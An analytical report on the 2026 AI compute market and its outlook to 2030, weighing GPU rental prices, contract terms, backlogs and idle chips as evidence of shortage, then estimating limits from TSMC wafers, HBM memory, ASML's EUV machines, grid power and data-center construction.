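A price comparison has to follow one chip model over time, because the average across all chips goes up whenever owners install newer, more expensive ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year. The four-year-old H100 also became more expensive after a long decline, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). This increase is a strong sign of a shortage, because owners normally have to discount an old chip once newer ones do the same work with less power.

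Prices kept rising into the autumn and then fell in November. In the table, the B200, B300 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, and the H200 is an H100 with more memory.

| Chip | Period in 2026 | Change in rent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Early September to early December | +40%, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour | Ornn |
| B200 | Early September to early December | +20%, from $5.52 to $6.62 an hour | SemiAnalysis |
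| B300 | Mid-October to late November | −24% | Ornn |
| H200 | Early to late November | −16% | Ornn |
| B300 and GB300 | October to November | −10% | SemiAnalysis (contracts) |

The B200 prices come from Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), the two Ornn declines from Parekh, and the last row from 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The 10% drop was the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts SemiAnalysis follows.

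The level of these prices is stronger evidence of a shortage than their changes. A gigawatt can power about 480,000 Blackwells at the GB200's power draw. Renting them out all year at $8.92 an hour each would bring in $37 billion, nearly what the gigawatt costs to build and equip. SemiAnalysis's lower price gives $28 billion, still almost twice what OpenAI paid per gigawatt-year in 2025. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) estimates that a cloud company earns back the cost of its chips in about nine months. Returns that high would normally attract competitors, who would drive them down by adding capacity, so something must be stopping them from adding it fast enough.

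Price indexes are less precise than they look. Ornn and SemiAnalysis differ by $2.30 an hour on the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week of October, based on 36 listings. Comparing a transaction price from one month with an advertised price from the next could therefore show a 29% increase even if prices hadn't changed.

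Average rents can also obscure differences between large and small tenants. In November SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU per hour to $10–12, which Parekh describes as about what Anthropic and Google already pay. Google's lease supports this, since $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs is about $11.50 per GPU per hour. Small tenants had been paying more, and the cut removed most of the difference. In response to the SemiAnalysis figures, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks, and that the declines were mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower connections. Musk has an interest in describing the market this way because he rents out large clusters.

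### Waiting times and contract lengths

A long wait shows a shortage only of the thing the buyer is waiting for. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom*, reported in June that a buyer could get new B300 servers in 8–16 weeks, down from more than six months in 2025. But almost every data center that rents out space in the United States and Canada was fully booked, and utilities were quoting four to seven years for a grid connection. A buyer who checked only server delivery times would have missed the shortages of data center space and grid connections.

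Contract lengths help show whether buyers or suppliers have more bargaining power. According to Burch and Margulies, few customers of small neoclouds want to commit for more than 12 months, because the chips could become outdated or cheaper. But for most of 2026, suppliers put nearly all new capacity into five-year contracts with the big labs and hyperscalers, and the market for leases under three years almost stopped. It had resumed by early December, when a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s (about 42 MW) from February 2027 and negotiate the price.

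凤凰网 lists three sources of this new supply. An Nvidia program with several neoclouds is adding more than 600 MW, mostly for leases of one to three years. The US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad has left about 300 MW without tenants, although the head of one neocloud told TechCrunch the figure might be 1 GW. These two sources total 0.9–1.6 GW, which fits the estimate of 1–3 GW open to new tenants in 2027. The third source is SpaceX, which has up to 3 GW under construction. If it finished half of that in 2027 and rented it all out, the total would be 2.4–3.1 GW, in the upper part of the range.

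How much buyers will pay for immediate capacity is another measure of the wait. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for about $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the price is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, and lower counting the Colossus 2 chips. OpenAI paid about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2025. Epoch AI thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

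The Colossus deal is evidence that compute was badly distributed as well as scarce. Second Thoughts argues that SpaceX's AI lab had too little use for Colossus 1, so one lab had a large data center to spare while another was running out of compute. By December SpaceX was short of compute itself, and Musk was asking to rent GB300s, but only ones that were already running. He wanted to run SpaceX's Grok model on them so that the company could use all of Colossus 2 that it hadn't rented out for training.

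In September both labs were also looking for much smaller sites than usual. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心* (李) summarizes a CNBC report that Anthropic had approached projects of 20–30 MW in Britain and the Nordic countries. OpenAI was also looking in the Nordic countries, and there were talks about US sites. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) links the search to delays in the labs' gigawatt-scale projects. A few megawatts at a site that already has power can be available long before a new campus is ready.

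Small sites can't replace the campuses. OpenAI would need more than 120 sites of 30 MW to add the 3.8 GW that its 2026 budget implies. The search for small sites is also not purely a sign of shortage, because labs would want some of them even if the large ones were on time. Small sites work well for inference, which the property firm JLL expects to grow from 9% of the world's data center workload in 2025 to 37% in 2030. OpenAI also said it was building a mix of capacity because different workloads need different infrastructure.

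### Limits on paying users

In the spring of 2026 AI companies, especially Anthropic, tightened usage limits or began charging by use instead of a flat fee. Second Thoughts also describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three occasions when failed attempts to free up computing capacity made the company's programming tool, Claude Code, perform worse, in one case for more than a month. A company wouldn't choose to degrade its main product, so this is good evidence that Anthropic was short of compute.

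Usage limits alone are weaker evidence of a shortage. A software engineer running several AI agents can use more computing in a day than a casual user does in a year. A lab that charges a flat monthly fee would lose money on such heavy users, so it has to limit them even when it can rent all the chips it wants. The limits also reflect one company's planning. OpenAI had reserved more capacity in advance and was under less pressure.

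By the autumn the labs were cutting prices. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token, the unit of text labs bill by, fell 39% in a month. Paid use rose 79%, but spending grew only 8%, compared with 40% growth in October. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the lower prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab turning customers away would have little reason to start a price war, so the shortage at the labs had probably eased since the spring.

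But falling token prices don't show that chips are plentiful. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year (quoted by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*). That is 29% a month, which would explain most of November's 39% price drop. If each chip did 1.4 times as much work as in October, serving 79% more tokens would take about 27% more computing capacity. The labs could hardly have installed that much in a month. More likely, many users moved to smaller models, or the labs had some idle machines.

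### Cloud backlogs

A cloud company's backlog is the contracted revenue for services it hasn't yet delivered. Much of it is for capacity that isn't due for years, so a record backlog doesn't prove that demand exceeds capacity now, though investors often treat it as proof. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add $276 billion to their combined backlogs, and those contracts end between 2033 and 2036.

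A backlog also grows when contracts get longer. At OpenAI's 2025 price, a one-year lease of 1 GW adds $14.5 billion to a backlog, while a five-year lease of the same chips adds about $73 billion. Suppliers insisted on five-year leases for most of 2026, so backlogs would have risen sharply even if demand for capacity had not grown. The useful comparison is between the part of the backlog due in the next 12 months and what the supplier can deliver in that time.

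Cloud executives' statements that they lack capacity have a similar problem, because investors would rather see slow growth blamed on short supply than on weak demand. A cloud company that pays a competitor for chips is stronger evidence of a shortage. Google, for example, rents from SpaceX even though Google owns more AI compute than anyone else. Burch and Margulies found that some large neoclouds were reselling capacity from small ones. Reselling means sharing the profit, so it makes sense mainly when the large neoclouds have no capacity of their own left.

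### Idle chips

An idle chip can be a sign of a surplus or of a shortage, depending on what it is waiting for.

| Why the chip is idle | What it shows |
|---|---|
| It is being shipped or installed | Nothing about demand |
| There is no powered site for it | Sites are short and chips are not |
| A tenant has reserved it but doesn't use it | The tenant reserved too much |
| It is running and no one will rent it at the market price | There is a surplus of compute |

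The second row describes Microsoft in 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said late that year that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Microsoft was therefore still short of compute, and powered sites were the binding constraint. Many people read his statement as evidence of a glut, but the glut was only in chips.

This could happen again on a larger scale. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and 中财网 describes concern that data centers won't be able to run them all. If they can't, some chips will be unused while rents are high.

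Evidence of a real surplus began to appear in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. The unsold servers may belong in the second row, since a buyer with nowhere to put a server has no use for it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly looking for tenants to take over servers they had committed to rent. This is clearer evidence of a surplus, because those servers already have a site.

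Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. But 50,000 H200s need only about 70 MW, roughly 2% of Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic was still adding newer chips, so it was probably replacing old equipment rather than cutting back.

### Do high prices mean a physical shortage?

Rents can double when the world is only slightly short of compute, or not short at all. Suppose suppliers have 20 GW to rent and large buyers have reserved 19 GW of it. Smaller developers want 1.5 GW at the old price, but only 1 GW is left. The 0.5 GW shortfall is 2.5% of total supply but a third of what the smaller developers want, so they may bid rents up sharply. If the large buyers then leave 0.5 GW of their reservations unused, rents are high even though there is enough hardware for everyone.

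The example resembles the short-term market for most of 2026, when few chips were changing hands and each deal had a large effect on the price. Some reservations were too big, since startups are now subletting servers. No one has published the total amount of unused reserved capacity, so we can't tell how much of the price increase it caused.

Duplicate orders can exaggerate demand further. If a developer asks three clouds for the same 100 MW, they receive requests for 300 MW in total. Burch and Margulies quote compute brokers who said demand exceeded supply by 50 to 1. If even 1 GW were for rent, demand would be 50 GW, more than all the AI capacity running in the world. So the brokers' ratio must count some buyers repeatedly, include requests that no one could pay for, or apply to a very small part of the market.

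Buyers are less likely to duplicate orders when doing so costs more. Most large compute contracts are take-or-pay (the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips), so signing two for the same need would be very expensive. Server orders require a 10–20% deposit, which a worried buyer might be willing to lose. SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, and an inquiry costs nothing. A forecaster should therefore give signed take-or-pay contracts the most weight and ignore counts of inquiries. If duplicates were common in 2026, cancellations should increase in 2027 as the new capacity opens.

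A few rich buyers can also raise prices for everyone else. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the 30% rise by May. If the highest bidders run their chips at full load, compute is scarce worldwide at the going price, regardless of who pushed the price up. If they leave the chips idle, other buyers are short because of hoarding rather than a worldwide shortage.

In mid-2026 the chips seem to have been in use. Owners with many idle H100s would have sold some, but Burch and Margulies found that used H100s were harder to buy than new B300s, because owners were keeping their old chips to rent out. Companies that dispose of used GPUs had also stopped receiving them.

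### What late 2026 can tell us about 2029

The H100's history shows how quickly a shortage can ease. In 2023 buyers competed for every shipment. Rental prices then fell until early 2026, even though developers were using far more compute. The 2023 shortage was a poor guide to prices two years later, and the low prices of 2025 were no better as a guide to 2026.

Part of that decline was ordinary aging, since the H100 had to compete with better chips. Aging lowers rents only for old chips, so comparing old and new chips helps separate its effect from changes in scarcity. The H100's rent rose in the spring of 2026 despite the chip's age, which points to a shortage. In November, rent fell further for the new B300 than for the old H200, a sign that the shortage was easing.

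The easing was limited. In December 2026, small clusters for early 2027 were getting easier to find, but large clusters that were already running were still scarce, and rents were at least about twice the long-term price. The shortage was probably of powered sites rather than chips, since buyers could get servers in weeks but couldn't get space.

None of this evidence settles what will happen in 2029. If sales follow the trend used earlier, nearly four-fifths of the chips sold by the end of 2029 will be sold after 2026. Current rents depend on existing chips, which will be a small part of the total by then, and on sites that developers planned in 2024 or earlier.

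Patel expects the shortage to last indefinitely, because the range of useful work that new models can do grows faster than the supply of compute. According to 龙, he also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 100 GW between them in 2030. In the middle case, that would leave others outside China less than 120 GW instead of 166 GW. His argument depends on how useful future models are, so a 10% fall in rents in one month is hardly evidence against it.

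Long leases are a better guide to 2029 than hourly rents because their prices cover that year. 22V Research estimated that recent Rubin deals, including Anthropic's six-year contracts with Nscale and Lambda, were priced at $16 billion per gigawatt-year. Short-term Blackwell rents come to $28–37 billion per gigawatt-year. Suppliers accept less for a long lease partly because it helps them borrow, but they would be unlikely to give up about half the rent for six years if they expected 2026 prices to last.

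## Checking whether chips and memory limit growth to 2030

In mid-2026 a buyer could get new AI servers within weeks but often had no powered building to put them in. Chip factories still have to grow very quickly to meet the forecasts for 2030. On the sales trend used earlier, annual AI chip sales would grow from about 20 GW in 2026 to 101 GW in 2030.

An AI chip goes through four stages. A factory, or fab, prints the processor on a silicon wafer. A memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging joins it to the processor, and an assembler builds the finished chips into racks. The slowest stage limits total output, so we need to compare the stages in the same unit, gigawatts a year.

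### What one gigawatt takes

The conversion comes from a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. According to Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometer (3 nm) process, 6,000 made on the older 5 nm process, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that HBM is built from. Applied to the sales trend, his figures give the wafers that AI would need each month:

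| Year | AI chips sold | 3 nm wafers a month | DRAM wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 GW | 140,000 | 430,000 |
| 2028 | 45 GW | 210,000 | 640,000 |
| 2029 | 68 GW | 310,000 | 960,000 |
| 2030 | 101 GW | 460,000 | 1,430,000 |

The estimates in the later rows are rough because many AI chips will use processes newer than 3 nm by 2030, and those chips may need more or fewer wafers per gigawatt.

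### Processor wafers

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. It doesn't publish wafer counts for each process, but Patel's interviewer used a round figure of 150,000 wafers a month for 3 nm. That is 1.8 million wafers a year, enough for 33 GW if all of them went to AI chips. Continuing the sales trend would take 30 GW in 2027, leaving less than a tenth of the wafers for phones and ordinary processors. TSMC therefore has to expand 3 nm production just to keep up with the trend.

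It is doing so at several sites. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, published a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, which gave these dates for new 3 nm fabs:

| Fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and expects to more than double its yearly output of 2 nm wafers in 2027. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and analysts expect it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027. Because a fab takes two to three years to build, much of the 2027 spending won't yield wafers until 2029 or 2030.

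TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there was still a large gap between demand and supply. He couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM outside China. They lost money on memory in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for three or four years. When prices recovered, they had no space for more equipment in their clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmaking machines stand. This was the main limit, and Patel expected new clean rooms to make little difference until late 2027 or 2028. To get capacity sooner, Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older chips.

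SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, even though it is expanding and has a strong incentive to do so. It kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its newest fab, M15X, reaches full capacity at the end of 2026, and the company plans to spend much more in 2027, partly on the first fab at a new site in Yongin.

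No memory maker reports its output in gigawatts, so we can only estimate a limit from growth rates. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). On the sales trend, AI chip sales grow by 50% a year, so AI's share of all DRAM has to rise by a factor of 1.2 each year (1.5 ÷ 1.25).

Suppose AI chips used 40% of the world's DRAM in 2026, supply keeps growing by 25% a year, and all other products together keep getting the same amount of memory as in 2026. If total supply was 100 units in 2026, AI used 40 and everything else used 60. In 2027 supply is 125 units, which leaves 65 for AI. That is 1.63 times the 2026 amount, or enough for about 32 GW.

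AI's starting share of memory is an assumption. Patel said consumer devices used more than half of all memory, and ordinary servers need some too, so AI's share was below half. The table also shows the result for 30%.

| Year | Memory for AI, 40% share in 2026 | Memory for AI, 30% share in 2026 | Sales trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 32 GW | 37 GW | 30 GW |
| 2028 | 48 GW | 57 GW | 45 GW |
| 2029 | 68 GW | 84 GW | 68 GW |
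| 2030 | 92 GW | 116 GW | 101 GW |

With a 40% starting share, memory makers can just about support the trend until 2029, but only if phones, computers and ordinary servers get no additional memory. This may be optimistic, because total supply grows more slowly when memory makers switch to HBM, which holds only a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary DRAM.

Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. Some of SK Hynix's customers are moving from HBM stacks with 12 layers to stacks with 8. The layers in 80 of the taller stacks are enough for 120 of the shorter ones, so customers can build more AI chips from the same memory supply. SK Hynix expects each layer to hold more in the next generation, which would make up for much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers.

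### Packaging and racks

Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck a few years ago. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places processors and HBM side by side on a base that carries signals between them. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and companies can add capacity for it faster.

However, the packages are getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages of about 43 square centimeters, five times the maximum area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (26 by 33 millimeters). It is developing versions with nine and fourteen times the single-exposure area. Counting packages would therefore understate how much packaging capacity AI needs. TSMC doesn't say how many packages it can make, so we can't convert its packaging capacity into gigawatts. Some of the 13 plants that TSMC plans to build in Taiwan over the next few years are for packaging.

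Rack assembly is the easiest stage to expand. Delivery times for new Nvidia servers fell sharply between 2025 and mid-2026, which would have been unlikely if assemblers were the limit. A shortage of a small part can still delay a rack. On TSMC's October call, an analyst said the lasers used in network equipment were among the parts in short supply.

### The EUV ceiling

Both processors and memory depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine shines light through a stencil to print one layer of a chip's pattern on a wafer, and each trip through it is called a pass. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers, 20 of which need EUV. Patel uses these figures to work out the machine time for a gigawatt:

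| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 55,000 3 nm wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million passes |
| Passes for the 5 nm and memory wafers | about 0.9 million |
| Total for one gigawatt | about 2 million passes |
| One machine: 75 passes an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% running time | 0.59 million passes a year |
| Machines needed to make one gigawatt a year | 3.4, rounded up to 3.5 |

Chipmakers already had 250–300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. If all of them made only AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

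Europe 2031 starts from the same 700 machines but gives a cumulative figure rather than a yearly rate. It estimates that they could produce chips for a total of 780–870 GW from 2026 onward, or 390–430 GW if half of their output goes to AI.

Europe 2031 doesn't show how it converted machines to gigawatts, but assuming six years of production gives a similar figure. If the number of machines grows steadily from 250–300 to 700, the average is 475–500, which over six years can make chips for 810–860 GW. A forecast to the end of 2030 should count only the five years from 2026, in which the machines can make chips for 680–710 GW, or 340–355 GW if half goes to AI.

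ASML has since announced faster growth than Patel assumed. In its July results, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. In October it said that even this expansion would not meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to raise its 2028 capacity further (Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026)).

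The next table assumes that ASML makes 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in each later year. It counts only the machines in place at the start of each year, because ASML takes each one apart for shipping and needs many months to rebuild and test it.

| Year | Machines at start of year | All output to AI | Half of output to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 GW | 39 GW |
| 2027 | 340 | 97 GW | 49 GW |
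| 2028 | 425 | 121 GW | 61 GW |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 GW | 76 GW |
| 2030 | 645 | 184 GW | 92 GW |

AI chips use about a quarter of the world's EUV capacity in 2026, at 20 GW. If sales stay on trend, the 101 GW in 2030 would take 55% of that year's capacity. Patel's August forecast, which adds 70 GW in 2028 and 90–100 GW in 2029, would take about 60%. AI chip production can grow faster than the number of EUV machines only while AI's share of their output is rising, so its growth should slow once that share stops rising.

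These limits could be too high or too low. If a gigawatt in Patel's calculation means facility power, dividing by a PUE of 1.3 cuts the half-share limit for 2030 from 92 GW to 71 GW of IT power. But he left out improvements in machine speed. ASML is raising the power of its light source and sells upgrades for machines already in use. If machines were 20% faster by 2030, the limit would rise from 92 GW to 110 GW.

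More money would not quickly produce more machines, because the parts are hard to make. AI companies could easily afford a higher price, since three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel estimates that a gigawatt data center costs roughly $50 billion. But each machine contains about 18 mirrors with nearly perfect surfaces, for example, and Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people work on the mirrors at Carl Zeiss, which makes them.

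### Ways around the limits

Patel expected the main limit to be clean rooms, especially for memory, in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested several ways chipmakers might get around these limits.

AI companies can outbid makers of phones and computers, but at TSMC they have already taken most of what they can get this way. In the third quarter of 2026, phones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 68%. Moving all of TSMC's phone-chip capacity to high-performance computing would increase high-performance capacity by about 31%, assuming that a dollar of revenue represents the same capacity in both. High-performance computing revenue grew by 22% in that quarter alone.

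Memory makers have more capacity they could move from phones to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In March, Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027 as memory became more expensive. The price of the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. But halving phone sales would free less than half of the memory phones use, because most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones, which contain less. The freed wafers would also yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of phone memory.

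AI chips could also use ordinary DRAM, which provides up to four times as many bits per wafer as HBM but transfers data much more slowly. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge carries 64–128 gigabytes a second, so it is 20–40 times slower, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Some users might accept slow answers at a low price, but Patel thinks the most valuable work also tends to be urgent.

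Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older processes such as 7 nm, which don't depend on EUV. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this might add 50–100 GW. Dylan Patel thought it could happen if compute became valuable enough, but considered it unlikely. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so a model has to be split across more chips, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. A gigawatt of these chips would therefore provide less useful computing power than a gigawatt of newer ones. These chips would also need memory, so they wouldn't help while memory is the limit.

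Samsung and Intel could take some of the orders that TSMC can't fill, which would help while the limit is clean rooms or TSMC's own capacity. But once EUV machines are the limit, a machine that goes to Intel is one that TSMC doesn't get. The same is true of Terafab, the fab project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity there, but insists on running any shared factory itself.

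Better chip designs can raise the limit on computing power without necessarily raising the limit on gigawatts. A gigawatt of Rubin chips provides about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 64 H100-equivalents per 3 nm wafer. If the next design does twice as much work per wafer with the same electricity, the same chipmaking machines would still produce 92 GW of chips in 2030, but those chips would have twice the computing power.

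### What "sold out" means

SK Hynix announced in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, but its output could still change before then, and others can still buy some.

The announcement includes both signed contracts and sales still under negotiation. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, explains that the contracts cover at least half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company plans to keep a similar share under contract in later years and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. Another customer can therefore still get memory by paying more, which leaves less for other buyers.

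The output SK Hynix has sold is also planned output. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company will build the shells of new fabs early, open the clean rooms in phases and install equipment according to demand. So its output in 2029 could be higher or lower than it planned in October 2026.

SK Hynix also reported that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply. As with requests for cloud capacity, some of that demand may be duplicated. The signed contracts are firmer evidence of demand because they require deposits.

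According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more chips for 2026, TSMC replied that it was sold out but could perhaps provide 5–10% more, and would work on a larger increase for 2027. Nvidia got most of the supply because it had ordered earlier and accepted contracts it couldn't cancel. A developer that orders only once a shortage is obvious will probably have to wait a year or more for its chips.

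When a supplier is sold out, its output is nearly fixed until it can add capacity. The limit on memory in 2027 is nearly fixed because a fab takes two years to build, but the limit for 2030 is much less so. In March 2026 Patel expected ASML to reach about 100 machines a year only by the end of the decade, but by July ASML was studying about 110 for 2028. The faster plan raises the theoretical ceiling for 2030 by about 11 GW a year.

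Customers may also scale back their plans. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that the shortfall ASML expects is based on customers' forecasts, which can still change before ASML delivers the machines. Some customers have asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030, but these inquiries are not sales.

### Which stage binds in which years

The table compares the two scarcest stages with the sales trend, using the estimates above.

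| Year | Sales trend | Memory limit | EUV limit, half to AI | Tighter stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 GW | 32–37 GW | 49 GW | Memory |
| 2028 | 45 GW | 48–57 GW | 61 GW | Memory |
| 2029 | 68 GW | 68–84 GW | 76 GW | Either |
| 2030 | 101 GW | 92–116 GW | 92 GW | Probably EUV |

This supports Patel's order, though EUV becomes the tightest constraint a little later than he expected, partly because ASML is expanding faster. In 2027 memory is very likely the tightest stage of chip production, because nearly all the fabs that can add output by then already exist or are under construction. Memory is probably still the tightest stage in 2028, when the first large group of new memory fabs starts production.

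It is much less certain which stage will be tighter in 2029 and 2030. If AI gets 60% of EUV output instead of 50%, the EUV limit for 2030 rises from 92 GW to 111 GW, and memory could again be the tighter stage. The two limits are also connected because memory makers need EUV machines too.

In late 2026 powered sites seemed scarcer than chips, but memory could become the main limit on AI capacity during 2027 if SK Hynix's forecast is even roughly right. The company expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double that year, while DRAM supply grows by about a quarter. However, SK Hynix benefits from the belief that memory is scarce, and secured power is often not yet available.

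Chip production could support close to the middle forecast for 2030. If sales follow the trend through 2029 and the EUV limit then holds them to 92 GW in 2030, the chips sold by the end of that year total about 276 GW instead of 285 GW. The high case, with 370 GW running, would require about 60% of EUV output to go to AI from 2028 onward, or EUV machines to become considerably faster. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on June 10, 2027, which should show whether its output can keep growing after 2028.

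## Checking whether power and construction limit growth to 2030

Most of the buildings for the chips sold in 2030 don't exist yet. In the middle case, AI capacity in the United States grows from about 12 GW at the end of 2025 to 185 GW in 2030. At a PUE of 1.3, the extra 173 GW needs about 225 GW of facility power.

### What a site needs before chips can run

A developer needs land and permission to build on it, then power from the grid or its own generators. It also needs transformers (which change the voltage), switchgear (which routes power and cuts it off during a fault), cooling equipment, and workers to install it all.

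| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Everything from buying land to opening | Can exceed 4 years |
| Construction, once the permits are in hand | 18–24 months |
| Grid connection | 4–7 years, or 7–10 in some cities |
| Large gas turbines | 5–7 years |
| Small gas turbines | Nearly sold out until 2028 |
| Transformers and switchgear | Mostly over 1 year, some parts 3–5 years |

The construction time comes from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), and the turbine waits from The Information in late 2025. Burch and Margulies gave the 4–7 years for a grid connection. The other figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

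These waits overlap, so the longest one matters more than their sum. Large cloud companies order transformers and switchgear well before they start construction. But one missing part can delay everything else, and the 3–5 year wait in the last row is for a single component inside large transformers.

Cooling has no comparable published figure, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect one type of cooling equipment to become the next big shortage. They also describe a New Jersey site where the developer promised the first 50 MW in four months but took 10–11, which is still fast for the industry. The shell went up quickly, but workers were still installing chillers in mid-December 2025.

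### Grid power and on-site power

Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 US data centers, with a combined 56 GW, that planned to build their own power plants. These plants don't need approval from a utility or grid operator (Fortune, 2026), but they have other requirements.

| | Grid connection | On-site gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for power | 4–10 years | 3–5 years for turbines ordered in 2025 |
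| Approvals | Utility and grid operator | Air-pollution permit, often a new gas pipeline |
| Main risk | Transmission lines arrive late | Breakdowns and fuel prices |
| Who repairs a failure | The utility | The developer |

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said OpenAI's campus in Abilene could grow to 20 buildings, but the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready.

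Oracle's campus in New Mexico, also for OpenAI, shows that generating power on site to avoid waiting for the electricity grid can mean waiting for a gas pipeline instead. Oracle applied for permits for two gas plants, each just below the pollution level at which stricter rules begin. State officials found that both could exceed it. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less, but these also need gas, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

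On-site plants are also harder to run than many developers expected. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site and that a Virginia data center ran on diesel for nearly 24 hours after its gas plant failed. AI workloads can change their power draw by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains generators. Batteries can absorb these swings, and S&P Global (2026) lists batteries at Abilene and at both Colossus sites.

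Many large sites will combine the two sources. Of the data centers due in 2026, only 3% planned to use on-site power alone, according to Latitude Media (2026).

### Was half of the 2026 capacity delayed or cancelled?

In April 2026, news outlets reported that half of the US data centers due that year would be delayed or cancelled. The claim goes back to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a February study by the market research firm Sightline Climate. Wang counted 777 projects larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW of this capacity in 2026, at about 140 sites, but only 5 GW was under construction. Because construction usually takes 12–18 months, Wang thought 30–50% of the 16 GW could fail to open by the end of the year.

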